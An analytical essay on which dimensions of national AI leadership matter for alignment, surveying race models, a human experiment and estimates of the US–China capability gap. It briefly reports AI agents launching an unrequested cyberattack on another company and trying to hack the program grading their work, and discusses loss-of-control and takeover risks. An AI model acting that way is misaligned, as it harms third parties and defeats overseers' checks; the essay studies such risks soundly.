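# Which dimensions of national AI leadership matter for alignment

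## What AI leadership means and what counts as an alignment outcome

A country has AI leadership when its companies, researchers or institutions are ahead of every other country's in artificial intelligence. Most discussion of it concerns the United States and China. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Some people who want their own country to lead give safety as one of their reasons. Whether they are right depends on what the country leads in and what they mean by safety.

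### Alignment and loss of control

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms". Under this definition, the humans can be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. This makes it hard to compare countries, because a chatbot that suppresses political criticism may be aligned with its developer but badly misaligned with its users. A narrower definition avoids this problem. The alignment outcome is whether the most capable AI systems pursue what their developers intend and whether people can still correct them. A system can meet both conditions and still do great harm if its developers want it to.

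Misalignment can arise unintentionally because developers cannot fully predict what behaviour training will produce. Sometimes the goal they set does not match the one they have in mind. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, training on feedback made AI systems more persuasive to the people who judged their answers, but no more accurate. In other cases the goal is fine, but the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither mechanism depends on the country where the training happens, so if the country matters for alignment, it must be because of what people there do about such failures.

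Loss of control is the severe case. Bengio and colleagues define it as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It requires a system that has the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the access to do damage. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and they also disagree about the concept. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that even writers who discuss the subject at length seldom establish what control is. It proposes defining control as how effectively people can do the things they want, which means people can lose some of it to quite modest systems. A narrower definition works better for comparing countries: people have lost control when they can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. This excludes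 gradual loss, in which a society comes to rely on AI for too many of its decisions.

The first of the three conditions is capability, so the focus is on frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

### Control of AI and power through AI

The phrase "it matters who leads" involves two questions: whether AI systems obey their makers, and who those makers are.

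One example of trouble with obedience is the cyberattack that AI agents at OpenAI, a leading American developer, launched on another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, as confirmed in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Nobody had told the agents to do this. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival American developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the targets had no connection with the task and that the agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. He adds that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so although the incident was misalignment, it fell well short of loss of control.

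Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes how state security agencies in Xinjiang, in western China, have combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance to repress people on a scale that human officers alone could not manage. As far as anyone can tell, those systems do what their operators want, so the harm comes from the operators' aims. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that AI can shift power among people and institutions even when it behaves as its operators intend.

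Much of the published case against authoritarian leadership in AI concerns harms that, as in Xinjiang, require AI that works for its owner. The dangers Anthropic discusses most are all of this kind: automated repression, the export of surveillance tools, military drone swarms and state hacking. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers and that powerful AI may remove that dependence. This argument gets stronger as AI becomes more obedient. Anthropic discusses safety more briefly, arguing that a neck-and-neck race would push companies on both sides to release models without prudent testing and would make governments reluctant to regulate. But most of its evidence there on Chinese developers concerns misuse, such as how readily a model answers malicious requests, rather than models acting against their developer.

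Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), an influential essay arguing for an American lead, used a similar order of argument two years earlier. It discusses world conquest and total internal control first, and then adds, "Every month of lead will matter for safety too."

Amodei addresses both questions in a single sentence, which Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticizes in *The Race to What?* Amodei writes that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will take chances with alignment that American companies work to avoid, and that such projects could dominate democracies militarily even if nothing went wrong. Bauschard objects that Amodei warns elsewhere in the essay of AI escaping human control, yet treats the same systems as obedient instruments of the state when he discusses China. Bauschard reads the sentence too hastily, since it covers both AI that escapes control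 and AI that obeys.

The objection holds for the military branch, which requires AI that follows orders. The other branch is a claim about how careful developers are, which can be tested with evidence.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) compares people who expect the first country with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to dominate the rest with people who expect superintelligence to end in human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The two groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance, but disagree about whether its operators will be able to keep control of it. Anyone who argues from the benefits of winning has therefore assumed that alignment goes well. Rendall and colleagues make the same point in terms of international relations, arguing that either a state with a decisive advantage or the AI itself could end up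 on top of the world order.

*How to make the best of the most important century?* (Holden Karnofsky, 2021) contrasts a "caution" frame, concerned with how people build transformative AI, with a "competition" frame, concerned with who builds it. The two frames often lead to opposite policies, because people in the competition frame tend to want speed, while those in the caution frame regard haste as a main danger. Karnofsky acknowledges that the frames can overlap, as when a country hurries now to gain a lead that lets it be more careful later. Karnofsky also worries that competition will get too much weight because people are more easily drawn to the idea of good guys beating bad guys. Power gained through AI still matters in this account, which ranks misaligned AI as the worst outcome and puts a permanently entrenched totalitarian regime in the next-worst group.

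### Six dimensions of leadership

A country can be ahead in at least six things that might bear on alignment.

| Dimension | What the country has more of | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | Ability in its best models | Benchmark scores, often merged into one index; the gap in months between comparable models |
| Compute | Chips, data centres and electricity to train, study and run AI | Data-centre capacity in gigawatts; counts of AI chips or supercomputers |
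| Deployment | Use of its AI at home and abroad | Surveys of firms and the public; model downloads |
| Talent | Researchers and engineers at work there | Affiliations of authors of leading papers; job titles |
| Standards-setting | Influence over rules that developers elsewhere follow | Foreign laws modelled on its own; developers that sign its codes |
| Safety research capacity | People, money, compute and model access for work on alignment | Staff and budgets of safety teams and government testing bodies; published safety research |

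The measures are less reliable than they look, and the choice of what to count can reverse a ranking. For compute, Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a note from the US Federal Reserve, gives the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing and China 14%. A white paper from a Chinese government-linked academy, cited in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), puts China ahead, 39% to 31%. The white paper counts "intelligent computing capacity", whereas Haag's figures come from observed AI supercomputers, which cover perhaps 10–20% of the world total. Haag also warns that Chinese data are opaque.

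Adoption is harder to measure. The American figures in Haag's note range from 9.4% in official statistics on firms to 82% in a survey that reports only a regional figure. Many private surveys give heavy weight to large firms, which use AI more. The time periods also differ, since the US Census Bureau asks about use in the past two weeks and the European statistics office asks about use over the year.

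Which country leads in talent depends on how good research is defined. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) distinguishes work in fields that are about to grow from work that turns science in an unexpected direction. The American and European share of work in soon-to-grow fields is falling, but they still lead in work that changes science's direction. Leadership in standards-setting has no accepted measure, though who signs a standard offers some evidence. Bengio and colleagues list Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories of the European Union's code of practice for AI, so a region with few frontier developers of its own has influence over American companies.

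### What published schemes count

Published accounts divide AI leadership into different dimensions. In its 2026 comparison, the consulting firm BCG scores countries on six "enablers" of AI supply: capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. The scores are based on nineteen variables. BCG scales most of these in proportion to the highest value in the data set, which is set to 1, and then takes an unweighted average within each enabler. The capability of a country's frontier models is one of six variables under intellectual property and counts as much as the number of AI patents. BCG measures compute by total data-centre capacity, because comparable figures for AI alone are not public, and by a score for access to the best chips.

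Anthropic instead names four fronts: intelligence (the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (political stability through the economic transition). It ranks intelligence as the most important, whereas BCG treats it as only part of one enabler. Two of the fronts, domestic adoption and global distribution, concern adoption, which is not among BCG's enablers.

Neither scheme includes safety research. In Anthropic's paper, safety is something a lead might help bring about, and a country could win on all four fronts without knowing how to align the AI it had built. Bauschard, who argues against the race narrative, also leaves alignment out of a list of twelve things a country could lead in, from cyber defence to technical education.

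### How weights decide a ranking

Many rankings are based on an AI index, which the Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) describes as a composite measure that tracks AI across various dimensions. Haag compares four widely cited indices of technology and AI, in which China ranks 2nd (Stanford), 11th (World Intellectual Property Organization), 23rd (Oxford Insights) and 30th (International Monetary Fund). Some of the spread arises because the indices use data from different years and cover anywhere from 36 to 188 countries. But Haag also warns that the choice of indicators, their weights and the way they are combined can obscure the core measures. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), the methods paper for Stanford's index, acknowledges the same pitfalls.

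The weights given to different dimensions can determine which country leads. Suppose an invented country, Aldria, scores 0.9 on capability and 0.5 on adoption, while another, Besmark, scores 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, Besmark leads by 0.75 to 0.70. With the same scores but two-thirds of the weight on capability, Aldria leads by 0.77 to 0.70. The order flips when capability's weight passes four-sevenths, about 57%.

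The index gives no weight to indicators it leaves out, so either country could close all its safety laboratories without changing its rank. Adding a safety research indicator only partly solves the problem, because in a plain average a high score on one indicator makes up for a low score on another. A country with perfect scores on capability and adoption and zero on safety research averages 0.67, which beats a country with 0.6 on all three. That may be reasonable for measuring economic competitiveness, but it is hard to defend for alignment, since more capability does not replace knowledge of how to control it.

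### Four pathways and a test

A country's rank on any index therefore doesn't settle the alignment question, which depends on how the country's position affects the behaviour of its AI systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. These three factors, together with a country's influence over other countries, suggest four pathways.

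*Time* is the period available for safety work before AI reaches a dangerous level. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

*Care* is how much testing and restraint developers apply with the knowledge they already have. Competition between companies or countries can lead them to accept larger risks to stay ahead, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Competition also influences governments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents American politicians of both parties invoking the race with China when they discuss regulation.

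*Knowledge* is understanding how to align AI systems and check that they are aligned. Unlike the other three, it can spread between countries. A method that researchers publish in one country can protect people who use AI developed in another.

*Leverage* is the ability to change what developers elsewhere do, through bargaining, trade or example. Anthropic argues that a lead in capability provides leverage, because a large American lead would make China more open to influence on safety.

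We test each dimension by asking whether changing it alone would change the odds of alignment, and if so, in which direction and through which pathway. The other dimensions are held fixed only at the start, so anything that follows from the change counts as part of its effect.

In the example of Aldria and Besmark, more compute can raise or lower the odds of alignment, depending on how Aldria uses it. Aldria's developers are 24 months from a dangerous level of capability, and its researchers need 30 months to learn how to keep such a system correctable, so they will be six months late. If Aldria doubles its chips and uses all the new ones to train bigger models, the dangerous level might arrive in 18 months, and the researchers will be a year late. If it uses half of the new chips for safety experiments, the dangerous level might arrive in 21 months and the safety work might finish in 20,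 a month early. These effects come through time and knowledge, but Besmark's reaction also matters. Its developers may cut their testing to keep up, which is a loss of care, or Aldria may offer them spare chips in return for inspections, which is leverage.

Suppose instead that the chips stay where they are and the two countries, one democratic and one authoritarian, swap governments. The swap changes the odds of alignment, through the care pathway, if one government would enforce tests on developers that the other would waive. If both would hold developers to the same tests and deadlines, the odds stay the same, however much the swap matters to the people living under those governments.

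## Why a lead in capability might make development safer

A developer with a rival close behind may lose its place if it stops for six months of tests. One that is a year ahead can run the tests and still finish first. This is the core of the case for a capability lead, and it works mainly through the time pathway. The case for a better alignment outcome needs four premises:

1. The closest rival is far enough behind for the leader to slow down and stay ahead.
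2. Extra time makes AI systems safer.
3. The leader chooses to spend the time on safety.
4. The safety it gains reaches every system that could escape control, including its rivals' systems.

A country that uses its lead to make its own AI safe may still face unsafe systems built by rivals. Suppose Aldria is nine months ahead of Besmark, and its developers pause for six months and fix a flaw that made their best system resist correction. Three months after they resume, Besmark's developers reach the capability at which Aldria paused, but their system still has the flaw. Aldria's caution helps only if Besmark adopts the fix or Aldria finds a way to contain the unsafe system. Aldria may also have less time than the nine-month gap suggests, because a follower that can copy from the leader may catch up faster.

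Anthropic made one version of this argument in May 2026, when it warned that a neck-and-neck race would discourage testing. The company wants an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which it expects to give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms for frontier AI. The warning is a reason to avoid a narrow lead, but a wide lead wouldn't necessarily produce caution, because an American company that no longer fears China may still fear another American company. Anthropic also doesn't estimate how long it would take to align the systems it expects by 2028.

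Others have guessed at how much time for safety work would help. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by how much time they allow: ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if a leading company uses its own lead. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months would fall within the government plan's range if developers spent all of it on safety. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* concludes that its plan for a company 1 to 12 months ahead "doesn't ensure a high degree of safety". It also assumes that the company leans towards proceeding and will accept a large chance of an AI takeover to improve its odds of winning. On those assumptions, the company has too little time for safety work and isn't inclined to spend even that time on it.

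### How much caution a lead buys

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of an AI race that several later models extend. A journal published it in 2016. It has four parts:

- *Capability.* Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ.
- *Safety level.* Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI works safely. Otherwise there is a disaster.
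- *Enmity.* The winner's payoff is 1 if its AI is safe, and a disaster gives everyone 0. A losing team gets 1 − *e* if the winner's AI is safe, where *e* is its enmity towards the winner. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- *Information.* Teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's.

The case for a lead corresponds to the version in which everybody's capability is known. Call the leader's advantage over the second team Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. So it holds back as long as

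(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the second team an incentive to overtake it, so it sets its safety level *s* to Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, or to full safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it.

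| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the top row, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.1 to overtake the leader, for a payoff of 0.1. Conceding is worth half the leader's safety level of 0.2, which is also 0.1, so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.3, overtaking would be worth 0.2 and conceding only 0.15, so the second team would overtake.

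A lead of 0.4 means the leader could take 40% of full precautions and still tie with a rival that took none. It doesn't correspond to any particular number of months. The formula describes the safest stable result. When enmity is below 1, less safe stable results also exist, because a second team that expects to lose is no worse off if it cuts its own safety further, and the leader then has to cut safety too to stay ahead.

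In the model, then, a bigger lead makes the winner safer, but the model simply assumes three of the four premises. It assumes that any team can be safe by accepting a lower score, so no team has to discover how to align an AI. It also assumes that the leader prefers more safety whenever its lead allows, and that the race ends with the first AI, so what the losers build afterwards doesn't matter.

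In the formula, lower enmity can have the same effect as a longer lead. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If every developer pledges half to causes that all of them value as highly as their own victory, effective enmity halves. In the top row of the table, the winner's safety then rises from 0.2 to 0.4 with no change in anyone's lead.

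The effect of a lead also depends on what the teams know. Take two teams with full enmity and a maximum capability of 1. If neither knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the chance of disaster averages 67%, because the average lead is one-third. (The average is also 67% when each team knows only its own capability.) A publicly known lead is therefore safer than ignorance if it exceeds 0.5 and more dangerous if it is smaller. This is a reason not to publicize a narrow lead. In practice, neither extreme applies to countries, because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and two governments may disagree about which of them is ahead.

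### When the follower will not slow down

A leader that slows down may still face a follower that doesn't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models two countries that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to maximize safety. A country that pauses can still win, but its chances are lower if the other races. In the model, a win by a racing country carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a win by a pausing country carries none.

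Four variables determine what the countries do. These are the capability gap, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and the cost of losing control, measured as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win. Armstrong and colleagues treat disaster as at most as bad as a rival's total victory plus nothing, since both are worth zero at full enmity. Roussel and colleagues let it be far worse. The result is four "strategic worlds":

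- *Safe Harmony*: both countries pause.
- *Trust*: both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- *Preemption*: both race, even if they know that a race may end in ruin.
- *Subversion*: the leader pauses and the follower races.

Preemption dominates near parity because racing changes the odds of winning most there. In one case that Roussel and colleagues plot, a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that a country level with its rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing while the other pauses. A leader with a 95% chance of winning when both countries behave alike gains only four points by racing. That gain is too small to justify a 15% risk of catastrophe, so the leader pauses.

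The follower sees things differently. Racing lifts its chance from 5% to 18%, and its recklessness can only cause a catastrophe if it wins, which it probably won't. It therefore needs a stronger fear of catastrophe to hold back than it would need at parity. Applying the same formulas to three levels of that fear gives the following results:

| Cost of losing control, relative to the benefit of a safe win | Countries level | One country far ahead |
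|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption: 15% chance of catastrophe | Subversion: 2.7% |
| 2 | Trust: 0% if both pause, 15% if both race | Subversion: 2.7% |
| 5 | Trust: 0% if both pause, 15% if both race | Safe Harmony: 0% |

When neither country fears catastrophe much, the gap cuts the risk by more than four-fifths. When both fear it greatly, the gap also helps, because the leader will pause whatever happens and the follower no longer has to trust it. In the middle row, the gap leaves the countries worse off, because at parity they could have agreed to pause and removed the risk, but a distant follower prefers to gamble.

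The 2.7% is the follower's 18% chance of winning multiplied by the 15% risk, and it depends on the premise about rivals' systems. Like Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues assume that the race stops when one side succeeds, which they list among the model's limits. If the follower finishes its own system anyway at the same 15% risk, and the leader can't prevent or contain a failure, the total risk goes back up to 15% and the leader's caution has achieved only a delay.

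A leader might also doubt that its own restraint lowers the risk at all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which every player bears the catastrophe, so the term for it appears in everyone's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy. The severity of the catastrophe therefore doesn't deter anyone from racing. The two models differ on whether a country can lower the total risk by holding back. A government that believes its rival would soon build the same dangerous system has no safety reason to wait, and a longer lead gives it one only if it can use the extra months to change what the rival builds.

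All these models start with the lead already in place, but how a country gets its lead can also affect safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing sacrifices some safety for speed and makes opponents more likely to race too. A country that widens its lead by accelerating also reaches dangerous capability sooner, so it may lose the extra time the lead was supposed to provide. Slowing the rival down avoids that particular problem. Anthropic mostly proposes measures of this kind, such as tighter controls on chips and on copying from American models, although it also wants democracies to adopt AI faster.

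### Racing inside the leading country

In the Armstrong model, the lead is the gap between the top two *teams*. If both are American, pushing the best Chinese team further back doesn't change the winner's safety, as long as all teams have the same enmity towards each other.

A larger national lead may not make development safer if the leader also has a close domestic rival. Suppose an American developer leads a domestic rival by 0.1, with an enmity of 0.2 between them, and a Chinese rival by 0.4, with an enmity of 1. Applied to each rival separately, the formula allows a safety level of 0.5 against the American rival and 0.4 against the Chinese one, so the leader chooses 0.4. If the lead over the Chinese rival grows to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5. Any further lead over China adds nothing, because the domestic rival now limits the safety level. A national lead can help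 up to that point, which comes sooner the more bitterly the domestic companies compete.

Even in Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, a small number of developers, all of them American, share the frontier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between such developers during a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory spends a fixed 5% of its compute on safety research and chooses how much to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out every laboratory's stake.

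| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
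| Common rule, no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the same research share for every laboratory, at the level that maximizes their joint payoff. Takeoff lasts 69 months under this rule, compared with 18 in the race. Laboratories go faster in the race partly because each can use a head start to raise its chance of winning the prize at the others' expense. They also go faster because each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which economists call an externality.

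Gan measures these forces by how much a month of delay must reduce danger before a laboratory will accept it. Under the common rule, the month must lower cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk, by 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3 points, of which 0.25 comes from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from the externality and 7.5 from the contest.

Each force makes the other worse, so the contest's share of the higher chance of catastrophe depends on which force one removes first, and neither order gives the "true" share. Removing the contest first cuts the chance from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between 75% and the chance under the common rule. Removing the externality first cuts the chance to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes 39% of the original gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

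These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the 50% research share, then sets the strength of the contest so that three racing laboratories end up at that share. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule cuts it to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race.

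The model also assumes that a year of safety research multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by about 0.36. Gan fits that rate to the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict regulatory regime would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If safety research had no effect, slower development would make matters worse, because people would spend longer exposed to dangerous systems. The model can therefore be used to estimate the value of extra time if safety research works well, but not to establish whether it does.

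Gan's model does not include a foreign country, but its rule limiting the delay to 12 months suggests how much a one-year national lead might help. If every laboratory in the leading country obeyed the rule, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 47%, which is a large improvement but still a terrible risk. Without the rule, the laboratories would race each other and the national lead would go unused. Restraint by one laboratory is a poor substitute. If one of the three adopts the 0.06% share alone, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when all three adopt the 0.06% share. Forcing all three to spend 25% of their compute on safety lowers the chance only to 54%, because they respond by moving more compute from customers to capability research.

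*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more laboratories make the race worse. Gan gives each added laboratory its own compute, whereas this paper divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms. As the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even when the expected value of success is negative. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), a school of public policy, that a firm that drops out would suffer in a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

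Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe once it arrives depends on the same critical number of firms. Below that number they lower the risk, since firms can put more into both speed and safety, but above it they raise the risk. So a country that gives its developers more chips could make them safer or more dangerous, depending on how many are competing.

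The two models give different predictions of what happens when one company holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model, how rivals react to a small step depends on the size of the prize, and with the baseline numbers they don't react at all. The difference matters for a country whose leading company wants to set an example, but neither model includes data on how real companies react.

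In Gan's ideal case, every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, which would remove domestic racing. No laboratory can get ahead, and each one's research advances the shared frontier, so each takes into account all the danger it adds. The laboratories slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out. What they publish also reaches foreign rivals, so a country that ended its domestic race this way would give away the national lead that was supposed to leave room for caution. A common rule at home avoids that conflict, but it needs a government willing to impose it.

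### An experiment with human players

The models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in a similar position by pairing online participants as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately, whatever the other player did. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency.

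A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the task. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 60% for some pairs and 90% for others. The researchers later added a group with a maximum of 10%.

The experiment's two main preregistered predictions both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate set of gambles, didn't predict their choices.

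Players were also more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. In the study's simpler regressions, the odds more than doubled. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. This is the study's most robust result, though it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in the preregistered type of analysis (*p* = 0.057).

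The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. For players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimate was that being ahead made unsafe choices slightly more likely. If that pattern is real, players who gain a lead by cutting corners don't become much more cautious once ahead.

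A game played for small sums of money can show that people react to a rival's risk-taking roughly as the models predict, even when the rules give them a personal reason to be careful. It is much weaker evidence about states. Governments have months to decide, advisers who disagree and only a rough idea of their rival's position. Recklessness in the game also endangers only the reckless player, whereas a loss of control over AI would harm everyone. That could make states more careful than the participants, because a catastrophe would be so much worse, or less careful, because each state bears only part of the harm it causes.

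The experiment also can't isolate the effect of a lead. Every participant had a rival, so there was no group without competition for comparison. Players got ahead partly by choosing unsafe development, so it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put them there. A better test would randomly assign leads of different sizes before the first round and make both players lose their earnings after a setback.

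## How long the US lead is and what it has been spent on

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The published figures mostly measure how long ago American companies reached a given level, but a government that wants to slow down needs to know how soon China would reach the next one.

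### Estimates of the gap

Researchers usually measure the lead by finding when an American model first performed as well as a new Chinese one. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) adds its own private tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a leading Chinese model, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarizes an earlier assessment. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only skill in cyberattacks.

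Other estimates come from individual writers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with proprietary ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison roughly tracks the gap between the US and China. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, examines Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Dan Wang gives a figure in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* without explaining his method.

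| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models on cyber, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
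| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 or 4.4–5.3 months, depending on the index |
| Freedom Frequency | American and Chinese laboratories, November 2026 | 6–9 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |

### Why the answers differ

Two widely read sources said in 2026 that the AI gap between the US and China had disappeared. Stanford University's AI Index called it "effectively closed" because Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7% in March (Business Today, 2026). In July, Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in a test of front-end coding.

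Both claims depend on the choice of tests. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced Kimi K3, but scaling01 points out that none covered cyberattacks, biology or serious mathematics. The table's estimate of 1.2 to 1.6 months comes from an index by Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, which at the time gave 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The longer estimate uses Epoch's index, which is based on how hard the results show each benchmark to be and how well it separates strong models from weak ones.

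CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test can matter. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test that involves rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Scores on the public test are close to the maximum, so it can't show much of a gap. Developers can also train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, placed it between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

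Artificial Analysis changed its index in late October, adding harder tasks and more private tests. The Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world dropped sharply, and by December the best Chinese model was in 12th place, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), thinks the new tests show a difference that the old ones missed. If so, part of the apparent American recovery in autumn 2026 is a correction of earlier scores.

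Even with perfect tests, "months behind" could mean two things. scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level). Suppose the leader scores 100 and gains 20 points a year, while the follower scores 90 and gains 12. The leader passed 90 six months ago, but the follower will take ten months to reach 100. A leader thinking of slowing down needs to know the catch-up time, and the forward gap is closer to it.

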